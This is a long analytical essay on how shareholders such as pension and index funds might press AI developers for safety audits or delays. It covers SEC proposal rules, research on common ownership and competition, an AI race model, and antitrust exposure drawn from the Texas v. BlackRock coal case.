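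Until November 2025, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal used to ask SEC staff whether they agreed. The staff then stopped giving their own view in most cases, but would send a letter of no objection if the company claimed a "reasonable basis" for the exclusion, as Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process For 2026 Proxy Season* (2025) explains. Accounts differ on whether this process will continue for the 2027 season. A&O Shearman writes that it will, while National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026) reports that staff will stop sending those letters too. Either way, a shareholder who thinks an exclusion is wrong will have to go to court.

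Shareholders filed 627 proposals in the 2026 season, 19% fewer than the year before. Social proposals fell by about a third, to 141, while governance proposals rose by about 21%. A&O Shearman suggest that investors moved to subjects that companies couldn't easily exclude. Six exclusions led to lawsuits. Three settled, two ended largely in the company's favor and one ended in the shareholder's. In one of the settled cases, AT&T had excluded a proposal requesting workforce diversity data as "ordinary business". New York pension funds sued, and AT&T agreed to include the proposal.

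An AI developer might make the same claim about audits. Under guidance from February 2025, SEC staff consider whether a social issue matters to the particular company, so a universal owner should explain why audits matter to the developer before mentioning its other holdings.

If the SEC abolishes the rule and nothing replaces it, a fund could still raise a proposal at the meeting, but it would generally have to prepare and send out its own voting materials. Engine No. 1 spent about $12.5 million on its campaign for board seats at ExxonMobil, though a single proposal should cost less. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that the company could also vote on the omitted proposal for any shareholder who returned the company's voting card without ticking a box to prevent this. The SEC separately plans to end the notices investors use to publish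 their arguments in its filing system (SEC (2026)).

State law could be stricter still. A 2025 Texas law lets qualifying listed companies require anyone submitting a shareholder proposal to own at least $1 million worth, or 3%, of the voting shares, hold them for six months, and solicit holders of 67% of the votes. A large pension fund would easily meet the $1 million test, but the 67% requirement is harder. If SpaceX, a Texas company, adopted these terms, the proposer would probably have to solicit Musk.

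### Proxy advisers

Most funds can't study every proposal themselves, so restrictions on proxy advisers affect them too. In April 2026, the Labor Department warned that an adviser may itself be an ERISA fiduciary. Indiana, Kansas and Oklahoma passed laws requiring advisers to make disclosures when they recommend voting against management. Texas and Kentucky require disclosures when the advice isn't solely in shareholders' financial interest, as their laws define it. Morgan Lewis reports that judges have blocked Texas, Kansas and Indiana from enforcing their laws against the parties that sued.

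The SEC sued ISS in 2026, and in November a court ordered the firm to hand over voting data and the identities of its clients, vote by vote. Proxy advisers can still recommend safety audits, but they now have good reason to avoid recommendations that lack a clear financial argument. Funds also can't assume their dealings with an adviser will stay private.

### A request for safety audits

Suppose a state pension fund and an index manager want an AI developer to accept outside safety audits. The developer is a Delaware company worth $1 trillion. The audits would cost it $100 million a year, or $1.25 billion in present value at an 8% discount rate. A catastrophic incident would destroy the developer and cost other listed companies $6 trillion.

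The pension fund has $100 billion invested evenly across the market, so it owns 0.1% of the developer and would bear $1.25 million of the cost. It would gain if the audits lowered the chance of the incident by more than about 1 in 5,600. Before acting, its board should record that estimate, the evidence for it, the cost of the campaign and the chance that the developer will agree.

If the board believes the audits would lower the chance by more than 1 in 800, the benefit to the developer alone would cover their cost. The fund should then make that its main argument, because it avoids the dispute over trading off one holding against another and satisfies even a strict reading of Florida's law.

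The index manager owns 6% of the developer's Class A shares, so the filing rules limit what it can say.

| Action | State pension fund | Index manager |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the board that audits would be wise | Allowed | Allowed |
| Vote for another investor's proposal | Allowed, with financial reasons on file | Allowed if it helps the fund whose shares it votes |
| File a proposal | Allowed while Rule 14a-8 lasts | Usually allowed, but unusual for a large manager |
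| Threaten to oppose directors unless they agree | Allowed | Likely to cost it passive status |
| Agree with each other how to vote | Could make both part of a group that must file | Could cost it passive status |

If the developer excluded the pension fund's proposal, the fund could sue, as the New York funds did. The fund's own legal risk comes mostly from state officials and members who think the campaign is political. Members of a traditional pension may struggle to win damages, because their benefits don't usually depend on the fund's returns.

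An asset manager needs notes of what it said in each meeting and voting terms that its clients have accepted. ERISA clients could complain, and so could investors in its AI fund if it voted that fund's shares to benefit its other funds. If the manager has agreed with a client not to vote that client's shares, it avoids most of this work but can't use those shares to help pass a proposal.

A British pension fund with shares in the same developer would have more freedom under UK law to explain why it wants audits. It would still have to follow the SEC's rules on filing and proposals, because those apply to all shareholders.

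## Whether common ownership weakens competition between AI developers

An investor who owns shares in several AI developers may want them to slow down even if it doesn't care about safety, because rivals that compete less can charge their customers more. Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold shares in competing companies, and some think it has already made airline tickets more expensive. If they are right, a pension fund that asks every developer to be more cautious could also help them behave like a cartel.

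### The weight on a rival's profits

Suppose two airlines fly the same route and one cuts its fares. It gains passengers, mostly from its rival, and average fares fall. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, point out that the rival then loses more than the first airline gains. A shareholder who owns only the first airline may be better off, but one with equal stakes in both loses money.

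The economist Julio Rotemberg modelled this in 1984, and O'Brien and Salop gave the theory its usual form in 2000. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, in *Common Ownership in America* (2021), set it out like this:

1. Each investor cares about the profits of all the companies she owns, in proportion to her stake in each.
2. Investors in the same company own different portfolios, so they disagree about what it should do. Its managers settle this by giving each investor some degree of control and maximising the weighted total of what the investors earn.
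3. The managers therefore care about a rival's profits to the extent that investors with control also own the rival.

The weight that company A puts on company B's profits is

Σ (control of A × stake in B) / Σ (control of A × stake in A)

where both sums run over A's investors. A weight of zero means that A ignores B's profits. A weight of one means that A values a dollar of B's profit as much as its own, as if the two had merged.

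For example, an index fund might own 20% of lab A and 20% of lab B, while each lab's founder owns the remaining 80% of that lab and none of the other.

| Who controls lab A | Calculation | Weight on lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Fund and founder, in proportion to their shares | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64) | 0.06 |
| The founder alone | 0 / 0.8 | 0 |
| Fund and thousands of tiny holders who replace the founder | 0.04 / (0.04 + almost nothing) | Almost 1 |

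The fund owns 20% of each lab in all three rows. It has nearly all the influence in the last row because the formula multiplies each holder's control by their stake, so tiny holders have almost no influence. The weight can exceed one. If the only large investors each own 1% of one company and 2% of another, the formula implies that the first company would prefer an extra dollar for the second to an extra dollar for itself.

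To match the AI developers more closely, suppose a founder has 10% of the shares and 55% of the votes, the index fund has 20% of the shares and 10% of the votes, and tiny holders have the rest. If votes measure control, the weight is 0.02/0.075, or about 0.27. But a founder with 55% of the votes wins every vote, so it is more realistic to give the founder all the control, which makes the weight zero. Backus and colleagues warn that no theory of voting supports making control proportional to shares, and they exclude Alphabet and Facebook from their data because of their special share classes.

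Index funds therefore probably do little to weaken competition among Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so it could give much more weight to its rivals' profits than these companies do.

The developers' direct stakes in one another are a bigger concern. Alphabet owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so each dollar of Anthropic's profit is worth about 13 cents to Alphabet's shareholders, including its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. This gives Alphabet a reason to want Anthropic to do well even if Page and Brin ignore the interests of index funds. Microsoft has a similar interest in OpenAI, of which it owns about 27%.

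### The dispute over airline fares

Azar and colleagues tested the theory on US airlines in a 2018 *Journal of Finance* study. Airlines suit this test because each route is a separate market with public fare data. To measure common ownership on a route, the economists multiplied each airline's market share by each rival's share and by the weight the airline puts on that rival's profits, then added up the results. If two airlines split a route equally and each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's profits, the measure is 0.25.

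They then compared changes in this measure with changes in fares on the same route. Fares on the average route were about 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership, which is a lot in an industry whose net profit margin was 4% in 2015. Passenger numbers tended to fall as common ownership rose, which counts against the idea that investors had bought into airlines whose routes were becoming more popular.

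BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors in 2009 provided a better test. Combining the two large portfolios increased common ownership more on some routes than on others. Expected changes in fares are unlikely to have motivated the deal, because airline shares were a small part of either portfolio. Using only these differences between routes, the economists estimated that common ownership raised fares by 10% to 12%, and that the deal by itself raised average fares by about half a percent.

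Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, object that the measure of common ownership mixes ownership with market shares, which could affect fares for many other reasons. When they recalculated it with real market shares and placebo ownership, they still found a strong link with fares. The link disappeared when they used real ownership and placebo market shares.

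But Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022) argue in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry”* that this second placebo was flawed. It held each airline's market share at its level in one chosen quarter, but set the share to zero whenever the airline was absent from the route. Suppose three airlines each have a third of a route and put a weight of 0.5 on one another's profits. If one leaves, the placebo measure falls from 0.33 to 0.11 although nobody's ownership has changed. A corrected version, which compares only airlines present in two consecutive quarters, showed fares rising with common ownership more strongly than in the original study.

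The correction answers the critics' main objection but not the others. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half the quarters between 2001 and 2014, and the original study assumed that its shareholders kept full control. Dennis and colleagues found a much weaker link between common ownership and fares when they assumed that shareholders lost control or their claim on profits in bankruptcy. The link was also no longer statistically significant when they assumed that investors influence airlines by threatening to sell rather than by voting. There is decent evidence that common ownership and fares rise together, but the size of any effect depends on who really controls an airline.

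### Profit weights since 1980

Backus and colleagues calculated the weights for pairs of S&P 500 companies, assuming that control is proportional to shares. The average weight rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017, mainly because investors of all kinds came to hold portfolios that resemble the index. People often blame BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, but the average had already reached 0.5 by 1999, when the three were much smaller. Splitting BlackRock and Vanguard in half would have lowered the 2017 average only to about 0.62.

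Taken literally, these weights imply very large effects. In a simulated market with eight equal competitors, the rise in common ownership raises prices from 1.21 to 1.56 times cost and more than triples profits. The weights also imply that more than 10% of S&P 500 companies had reason in 2017 to transfer profits to another company. The economists find this implausible and suspect that shareholders' wishes only partly reach managers.

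Profits in the simulation rise by only about 70% if one of the eight competitors has no common owners, because that company keeps its prices low and the others have to respond. The AI industry has several companies like this. A founder with full control and little money invested in rival companies has no reason to compete less hard to protect their profits, and neither does a state-backed developer abroad.

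### How managers might get the message

Critics of the theory ask how an index fund's preference for less competition could reach the people who set prices. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2022) proposes that it works through executive pay. A chief executive whose wealth depends heavily on her company's performance works harder to cut costs. Lower costs lead to lower prices, which hurt rivals. Shareholders who also own the rivals therefore gain less from strong incentives and tolerate weaker ones. This mechanism doesn't require anyone to discuss prices, or the chief executive to know who owns her company.

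The economists found that a company at the 75th percentile of common ownership gave its chief executive incentives about 10.5% weaker than a company at the 25th percentile. To check whether common ownership was the cause, they looked at companies already in the S&P 500 when a competitor joined it. Index funds then buy the competitor, so the first company's shareholders care more about the competitor, while their stake in the first company stays the same. The incentives of the first company's chief executive gradually weakened after the competitor joined, but had not been weakening before.

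This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it concerns pay rather than prices. It also applies poorly to most AI developers, because founders such as Mark Zuckerberg already own so much of their companies that pay packages are unlikely to change their incentives much.

Common ownership could matter more at Microsoft, and Anthropic's entry into the main indices gives index funds a stake in both companies. Suppose these funds together own 20% of Microsoft and 20% of Anthropic's freely traded shares, or about 1.2% of the whole company. If we treat the funds as one investor and Microsoft's other shareholders as tiny, Microsoft would put a weight of 0.06 on Anthropic's profits, relative to a weight of one on its own. The weight on Anthropic's profits would approach one if all of Anthropic's shares traded freely and the funds bought 20% of them.

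Weaker incentives might make a developer less eager to rush out a model, but a chief executive under little pressure may also be slower to fix the company's security.

### Owning the customers as well

A universal owner has less to gain from high prices than the investor with two airlines, because it also owns shares in many of the customers. A study of the lithium industry applies the same profit weights to suppliers and their customers as well as to competitors (*Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access*, 2026). Gordon argues that a cartel helps diversified investors only if it takes more from households than the other companies in the portfolio lose. He doubts this is true even of airlines, whose most profitable passengers travel on business.

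Suppose AI developers raise their prices and collect another $10 billion a year, and customers also give up uses of AI worth $2 billion to them. An owner of 1% of every listed company gains $100 million from its shares in the developers. If listed companies bear half of the customers' $12 billion loss, the owner loses $60 million on its other shares and still gains overall. If they bear nine tenths, it loses $108 million on those shares and would have preferred lower prices.

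*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* finds that airfares rise when the same investors own more of several airlines, but fall when airlines' investors own more of other industries. Ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with lower fares, and ownership by other common owners with higher fares. These findings suggest that a technology fund that owns several AI developers and few of their customers threatens competition more than a world index fund does.

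Besides possibly raising prices, common ownership could slow innovation, because common owners may gain less from an invention that mainly takes customers from a rival they also own. Developers could also avoid competing by specialising, for example with one selling mostly to programmers and another to film studios. *Characteristics Design* (2026) models companies that choose their products' features as well as their output, and finds that common ownership then has no clear overall effect on output or welfare.

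### A race in which safety costs speed

Less competition might also make AI safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, study a race to build the first very powerful AI under these assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
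- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds.

The parameter e, called "enmity", measures how much a team minds a rival's success, so 1 − e plays the same role as the profit weight w.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × (1 − w). But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

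s = μ / (n × (1 − w))

or at total safety if this exceeds 1. With five developers, μ at 1 and no weight on rivals, s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

In the model, a disaster is worth zero to every team, but a universal owner would also lose money on its other holdings. We can include that loss by assuming, as in the earlier examples, that the winner is worth $1 trillion and a disaster costs other listed companies $6 trillion. If a developer gives those companies the same weight, w, that it gives its rivals, the top of the fraction becomes μ × (1 + 6w).

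| Weight w | Chance of disaster if developers count only rivals' profits | Chance if they also count harm to other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.06 | 79% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

Developers' concern for the rest of the economy improves safety much more than their concern for rivals. Even developers that gave no weight to one another's profits would take full precautions if they gave the rest of the economy a weight of about two thirds. So shareholders don't need to weaken competition to make AI safer, at least in this model. But in the founder-controlled example, the weight was between 0 and 0.06, which is too low for either kind of concern to help much.

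The percentages are only illustrations. The model has a single winner and a single chance of disaster, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can learn from near misses. It also gives every team the same enmity, so it can't show what happens when one reckless developer ignores the others' interests.

Some of the disclosure investors want could increase risk. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are, because a leader with a close competitor cuts its precautions to stay ahead. If every developer counts only its own profits and its rivals', giving the latter a weight of 0.5, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 67%. Investors should therefore be more cautious about asking how close a developer is to its next model than about asking for its security record. Asking for the results of dangerous-capability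 tests falls in between, because they show both how risky and how capable a model is.

### Whether lowering systematic risk escapes the objection

Gordon thinks the debate on common ownership does little to weaken the case for systematic stewardship. He concedes that common ownership "may indeed restrict output and raise prices". But a cartel enriches shareholders at the expense of customers, whereas preventing an economic collapse protects shareholders, customers and workers alike. After the financial crisis, share prices fully recovered, while many people who lost their jobs never made up for the damage to their careers. He even suggests that common ownership could be a virtue when governments fail to deal with a threat as serious as climate change.

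His argument works well for safety measures that don't slow any developer down. If index funds persuade every developer to protect its models from theft, customers can still buy the same models and will pay only slightly more, if anything.

A delay is harder to defend because it withholds a better product from customers. Suppose all the leading developers release their next models three months late. Customers lose $100 billion, and listed companies bear half of that loss. The developers earn an extra $30 billion, because no new model forces down the price of the old ones. The delay also lowers the chance of an incident that would cost other listed companies $6 trillion and society as a whole $12 trillion.

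| Fall in the chance of the incident | Fund with 1% of the developers only | Owner of 1% of every listed company | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | Gains $300 million | Loses $140 million | Loses $58 billion |
| 0.5 percentage points | Gains $300 million | Gains $100 million | Loses $10 billion |
| 1 percentage point | Gains $300 million | Gains $400 million | Gains $50 billion |

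The AI fund always favours the delay, even if it makes nobody safer. The universal owner's preference matches society's interest in the top and bottom rows, but it also favours the delay in the middle row, where society loses. It shares fully in the developers' extra profits but bears only half of their customers' losses, so it supports any delay that lowers the chance of the incident by more than about 0.33 percentage points. Society benefits only if the delay lowers that chance by more than about 0.58 percentage points.

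Gordon's claim therefore depends on how much the delay improves safety, which nobody can measure well. Developers that wanted to protect their profits could describe the same three-month delay as a safety measure, and some might sincerely believe it.

A delay by a single developer raises fewer concerns about competition, since customers can buy from its rivals, but it is subject to the waterbed problem. A joint delay would probably do more for safety, but it is also the kind of conduct that worries economists who study common ownership.

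## Antitrust law and joint action by investors

Lawyers also worry about joint delays. Thirteen American states have sued the three biggest index fund managers for allegedly agreeing to make coal companies produce less. The judge's 2025 ruling in the case, *Texas v. BlackRock*, is the best guide so far to what investors may jointly ask of AI developers, although the case is not about AI.

### Two American statutes

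Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements that restrain trade. A plaintiff has to show that at least two separate parties made an agreement and that it harmed competition in a particular market. An investor who acts alone therefore can't violate Section 1.

Courts read the ban as covering only unreasonable agreements. Some agreements, such as a deal between competitors to cut output, are illegal "per se", which means courts won't consider justifications for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", studying the market to decide whether the agreement raised prices, cut output or lowered quality.

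Section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914) bans buying shares if the purchase, or the way the owner later uses the shares, may substantially lessen competition. The ban applies even if the owner has made no agreement with anyone and doesn't control the company. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over its 23% stake in General Motors, a big customer for its paint and fabrics. Du Pont had bought the shares about four decades earlier, but the Court held that the government can sue whenever a stake threatens competition.

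The Clayton Act exempts people who buy shares "solely for investment", and index funds rely on this exemption. But it has a second condition, which is that the investor must not use the shares, "by voting or otherwise", to lessen competition substantially or to attempt it. A fund that bought shares only to track an index can therefore lose the exemption years later because of how it votes. (The SEC's test for passive investors is a separate matter.)

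Customers who win an antitrust case can normally collect three times what they overpaid, and each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole amount. In the earlier example of a joint three-month delay, the developers earned an extra $30 billion. If a court found that an illegal agreement had caused this, the damages could reach $90 billion.

### The case against the coal investors

Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, and two more states joined in January 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) sets out their argument:

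1. The three managers together own 25% to 34% of seven listed coal producers, and about 8% and 11% of two others.
2. All three joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) in 2021. Its members aimed for net zero emissions from everything they managed by 2050. BlackRock and State Street had also joined Climate Action 100+ in 2020.
3. A coal company has no realistic way to cut the emissions from its coal except to produce less of it.
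4. The managers put pressure on the companies. BlackRock and State Street voted against directors over poor climate disclosure, and Vanguard held meetings with at least four of the companies.
5. Between 2019 and 2022 the price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose by 25.5%, while the listed companies cut their output by 19.2%. In the South Powder River Basin, a western mining region, the price rose by 21.2% and their output fell by 18.2%.

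The states say households paid for this through their electricity bills. BlackRock called the theory "absurd" and State Street called the case baseless, according to ESG Today's *Vanguard Pays $29.5 Million to Settle Multi-State Anti-ESG Lawsuit*.

Privately owned producers in the South Powder River Basin increased their output by 6.1% over the same years. The states cite this as evidence that the listed companies could have expanded too. It is also a small example of the waterbed problem. The listed companies supplied 63.5% of that market, according to figures in Baker McKenzie's *FTC and DOJ File Joint Statement of Interest*. If private producers supplied the rest, their increase replaced less than a fifth of the output the listed companies cut.

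On 22 May 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a statement of interest supporting the states. It was their first formal statement in federal court on common shareholdings. They accepted that the law protects most index fund investing and ordinary work on corporate governance, but said it doesn't protect a manager who uses shares in competing companies to encourage a market-wide cut in output.

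The agencies were open about their political aims. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the filing served the administration's mission to "protect coal". An administration that wanted faster AI development could easily object in the same way to investors who asked for slower development. The fund industry's trade body, the Investment Company Institute, objected in its *ICI Statement on FTC and DOJ Filing in Texas Case* (2025) that the law requires managers to serve the best interest of the savers whose money they invest.

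### What the judge decided

On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle dismissed three consumer protection claims and let the rest of the case go ahead, including every state and federal antitrust claim. (The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* reports that he dismissed the state antitrust claims, but the opinion keeps them.) Like the judge in the Meta case, he took the allegations as true for the time being and didn't find that anyone had broken the law.

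Kernodle had little difficulty rejecting the managers' objections to the Clayton Act claim. Their combined stakes were larger than du Pont's 23% in seven of the nine companies. The managers argued that an investor "uses" shares only by taking drastic steps such as demanding board seats, and that any broader reading would destroy the exemption, since every institution votes and meets companies. Kernodle replied that owning competitors isn't illegal in itself and that voting for better governance remains safe, but that an investor loses the exemption by using the shares to reduce competition. He knew of no earlier ruling on whether common ownership by investors can violate section 7, although the government had challenged financial investors before. In the 1970s, it sued a bank that held 27% of one company and 14% of a competitor.

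The Sherman Act claim was, in his words, "a close call". The states had no direct evidence of a deal between the three managers. Joining a climate coalition is a promise to the public, and Kernodle didn't think it was necessarily a promise to the other members. But he found enough circumstantial evidence to continue:

- The managers behaved alike. BlackRock and Vanguard joined NZAM on the same day, and State Street followed within weeks.
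- They shared a moral motive, to fight climate change, and a financial one, because coal profits soared in 2022. Each was also more likely to succeed if the others joined in.
- They allegedly pressed the companies to reveal how much coal they planned to produce.

Kernodle chose the rule of reason for this claim. A deal between coal companies to cut output would be illegal per se, but the managers are investors, and courts had little experience with a deal like theirs. The managers can therefore try to show that their conduct didn't harm competition. They can't defend it by citing climate goals, because good intentions don't excuse an antitrust violation.

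The states may well fail to prove that the managers caused the fall in output. American coal production had been shrinking for years, and fuel prices rose around the world after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The managers also say the comparison should start in 2020, which would show output rising. The states answer that lockdowns depressed demand that year. Kernodle left this dispute for later.

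### Vanguard settles

Vanguard left the case in February 2026. It denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $29.5 million and to follow a set of "passivity commitments" for five years. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) and the Climate Litigation Database describe the main terms. Vanguard will not:

- advocate any particular course of action to reduce a company's carbon emissions
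- use its shares to direct a company's business strategy
- threaten to sell shares to influence a company
- nominate directors or file shareholder proposals
- belong to the investor network PRI

Vanguard must also offer a choice of voting policies to investors in funds that hold at least half of its US equity fund assets, and it must help the states with their case against the other two managers.

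The Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Secures Industry-Changing Agreement from Vanguard* (2026) presents these as the strongest such commitments in the industry. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thinks they largely describe what managers already do. That is a fair description of some, since large index managers rarely nominate directors, but leaving PRI is a real change.

Most of the settlement's terms aren't limited to climate. Until 2031, Vanguard can't file a proposal for AI safety audits or threaten to sell an AI developer's shares. It can still vote for another shareholder's proposal, because the settlement requires it to seek the best long-term returns for investors "in each fund". A vote that costs a developer money but protects the other holdings in a world index fund could arguably meet that standard.

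BlackRock and State Street kept fighting the case, arguing that too many other markets and companies stood between their investments and household electricity prices, as Perera (2026) reported in May in *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*. By early November, the judge had narrowed the case but kept claims that Iowa and Nebraska brought for their electricity consumers, according to Jarvis (2026) in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*. There seems to have been no trial or final judgment by early December.

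### Leaving the climate coalitions

Managers began to leave the two coalitions well before the states sued.

| Manager | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | Left NZAM, December 2022 | Wanted to make clear that it speaks for itself |
| JPMorgan Asset Management | Left Climate Action 100+, February 2024 | Had built its own stewardship team |
| State Street | Left Climate Action 100+, February 2024 | New requirements conflicted with its independence in voting |
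| BlackRock | Moved its Climate Action 100+ membership to its international arm, February 2024 | Legal concerns in the United States |
| BlackRock | Left NZAM, January 2025 | Membership caused confusion and legal inquiries |

NZAM suspended its activities a few days after BlackRock left.

The departures of February 2024 came after Climate Action 100+, in its second phase, asked members to press companies to cut emissions as well as disclose them. This brought the coalition closer to asking for lower output. The House Judiciary Committee also put pressure on managers and coalitions by demanding documents, and in June 2024 its Republican staff accused them of forming a "climate cartel".

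Texas put BlackRock on its blacklist in 2022 for taking part in initiatives like Climate Action 100+, and two state funds then withdrew billions of dollars, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). BlackRock came off the list in June 2025. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the firm had won back the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them. Its recovery in Texas thus came partly from investments that pay off when AI grows.

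Condon said in her March 2025 lecture that the lawsuits might not hold up in court but had already discouraged investors from pressing companies (ECGI). The lawsuits look less likely to fail since Kernodle's ruling. Their discouraging effect applies to AI too, because a manager that has just left a climate coalition is unlikely to found a similar one for AI.

### Requests to AI developers, from safest to riskiest

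No court appears to have judged an investor's request to an AI developer, so this ranking relies on the reasoning in the coal case.

| Request | Do investors act together? | Effect on what customers can buy | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One investor asks one developer for a safety audit | No | Little or none | Very low |
| Many investors publish a standard for reporting past incidents and test results | Yes | Little or none | Low |
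| The standard also covers release dates and planned training runs | Yes | Could help developers to coordinate | Moderate |
| Many investors ask every developer to delay its next model | Yes | Customers wait for a better product | High |

An investor that requests an audit on its own makes no agreement with other investors, so section 1 of the Sherman Act isn't a problem. Section 7 of the Clayton Act isn't much of a problem either, since an audited developer can sell as much as before. The government's filing in the coal case describes talking to directors about "best practices for governance structures and oversight processes" as typical behaviour for an asset manager. Stinson's *FTC and DOJ Provide Critical Clarity on Passive Investment Rules* treats this as the agencies' first explicit confirmation that such talks are compatible with passive investment.

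Some requests carry antitrust risk even when an investor makes them alone. If BlackRock asked Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each to hold back a model, section 7 of the Clayton Act could apply without any agreement between BlackRock and another investor.

The antitrust risk of a common disclosure standard depends on what companies have to disclose. Courts have long allowed trade bodies to certify products as long as companies remain free to sell without the certificate. Kernodle distinguished the climate coalitions from such bodies because the coalitions asked their members for commitments that threatened a whole industry's output.

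He also let the states bring a separate claim about information. Suppose each tonne of coal releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a company publishes a target of 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the coal it will sell in 2030. Its competitors can work out that it plans to sell 50 million tonnes of coal, and they can cut their own output with less fear of losing customers. Courts are most suspicious of information about the future.

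Rivals would learn similar things from an AI developer's release dates, chip orders and planned training runs, but not from a record of last year's security breaches. Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race gives investors another reason not to ask about future capabilities.

Antitrust risk also depends on how investors enforce a standard. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) points out that the court in that case relied partly on the managers' similar votes on disclosure. Investors who publish a standard together should therefore decide separately how to vote. The October 2026 joint statement on AI governance looks fairly safe under antitrust law because it does not mention output.

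### Why a delay resembles an output restriction

Asking every developer to hold back its next model most closely resembles the coal case, because withholding the model denies customers a better product and keeps the price of existing models higher. A court might well treat the withholding as a cut in output even if developers sold just as much access to their existing models as before.

According to the states, a coal company can reduce emissions only by producing less, but an AI developer can make a model safer and still sell as much of it. Investors can use this difference by asking for safety tests instead of release dates. If the standard is "release no model until it passes these tests", a developer that prepares well may lose no time, whereas "release no model before June" makes every developer wait, however safe its models are. A fixed 90-day waiting period is closer to a release date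 than to a test.

An open letter could even create a conspiracy between the developers. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), which Kernodle cites, a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Each distributor could see that the plan would work only if the others took part. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had conspired, without proof that they had discussed it. AI developers that all delayed after receiving one letter from their shareholders would be in a similar position.

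Investors' one good defence at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic would be that the founders can outvote them. The Supreme Court thought du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors especially powerful because many small holders owned the rest. A similar stake would carry less power at a founder-controlled company, where the remaining votes are concentrated. The defence is weaker at Microsoft. Using it would also require a pension fund to tell the court that its campaign had little chance of working.

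The safety benefits of a delay would be a much weaker antitrust defense than one might expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped members of an engineers' society from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous and struck the rule down. Kernodle cites another old case for the principle that a restraint isn't lawful just because it does good "on some ultimate social reckoning".

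A universal owner supports a delay because its banks, hospitals and power companies gain more than the customers for AI lose, but a court would look mainly at the customers. This is a serious problem for universal owner theory. If a pension fund documents the benefit to its other holdings, as fiduciary law encourages it to do, a plaintiff could use that record as evidence of motive. Morgan Lewis (2025) advises companies with environmental commitments to ensure their statements accurately reflect a strategy they chose independently. The same advice makes sense for an investor who wants safer AI.

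### Agreements between the developers

Developers that agreed to slow down would face a greater antitrust risk than their shareholders. They compete directly, so a court could find the agreement illegal per se without considering whether it improved safety. Amodei's proposal that companies agree on limits to the pace of progress comes close to such an agreement. The developers would probably call it a safety standard and ask the court to apply the rule of reason, but after National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, I wouldn't want to rely on that argument.

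Congress doesn't appear to have exempted AI safety agreements. It has exempted other industries, and Kernodle wrote that anyone who wants special treatment should ask Congress, not a judge. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. But a favourable answer wouldn't bind customers or state governments, and states brought the coal case.

The developers have legally safer ways to slow down. Any of them can delay a model by itself, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Publicly offering to wait if rivals do carries legal risk, because the FTC has gone after companies that publicly invited competitors to raise prices, even when nobody accepted. Developers can also lobby together for a law. American courts protect joint lobbying, even for a law that would reduce competition, and this protection covers investors too. A hundred pension funds could ask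 Congress to require a 90-day wait with much less legal risk than if they asked the developers directly for the same wait.

### Britain and the European Union

Condon notes that European regulators have explicitly permitted companies and investors to work together on environmental and social goals, while the United States has become less permissive.

Britain's competition authority published guidance on environmental agreements in 2023. When it assesses a climate change agreement, it counts benefits to all British consumers, not only those who buy the product. Universal owners think in a similar way. But the guidance covers only environmental goals, so AI developers can't rely on it.

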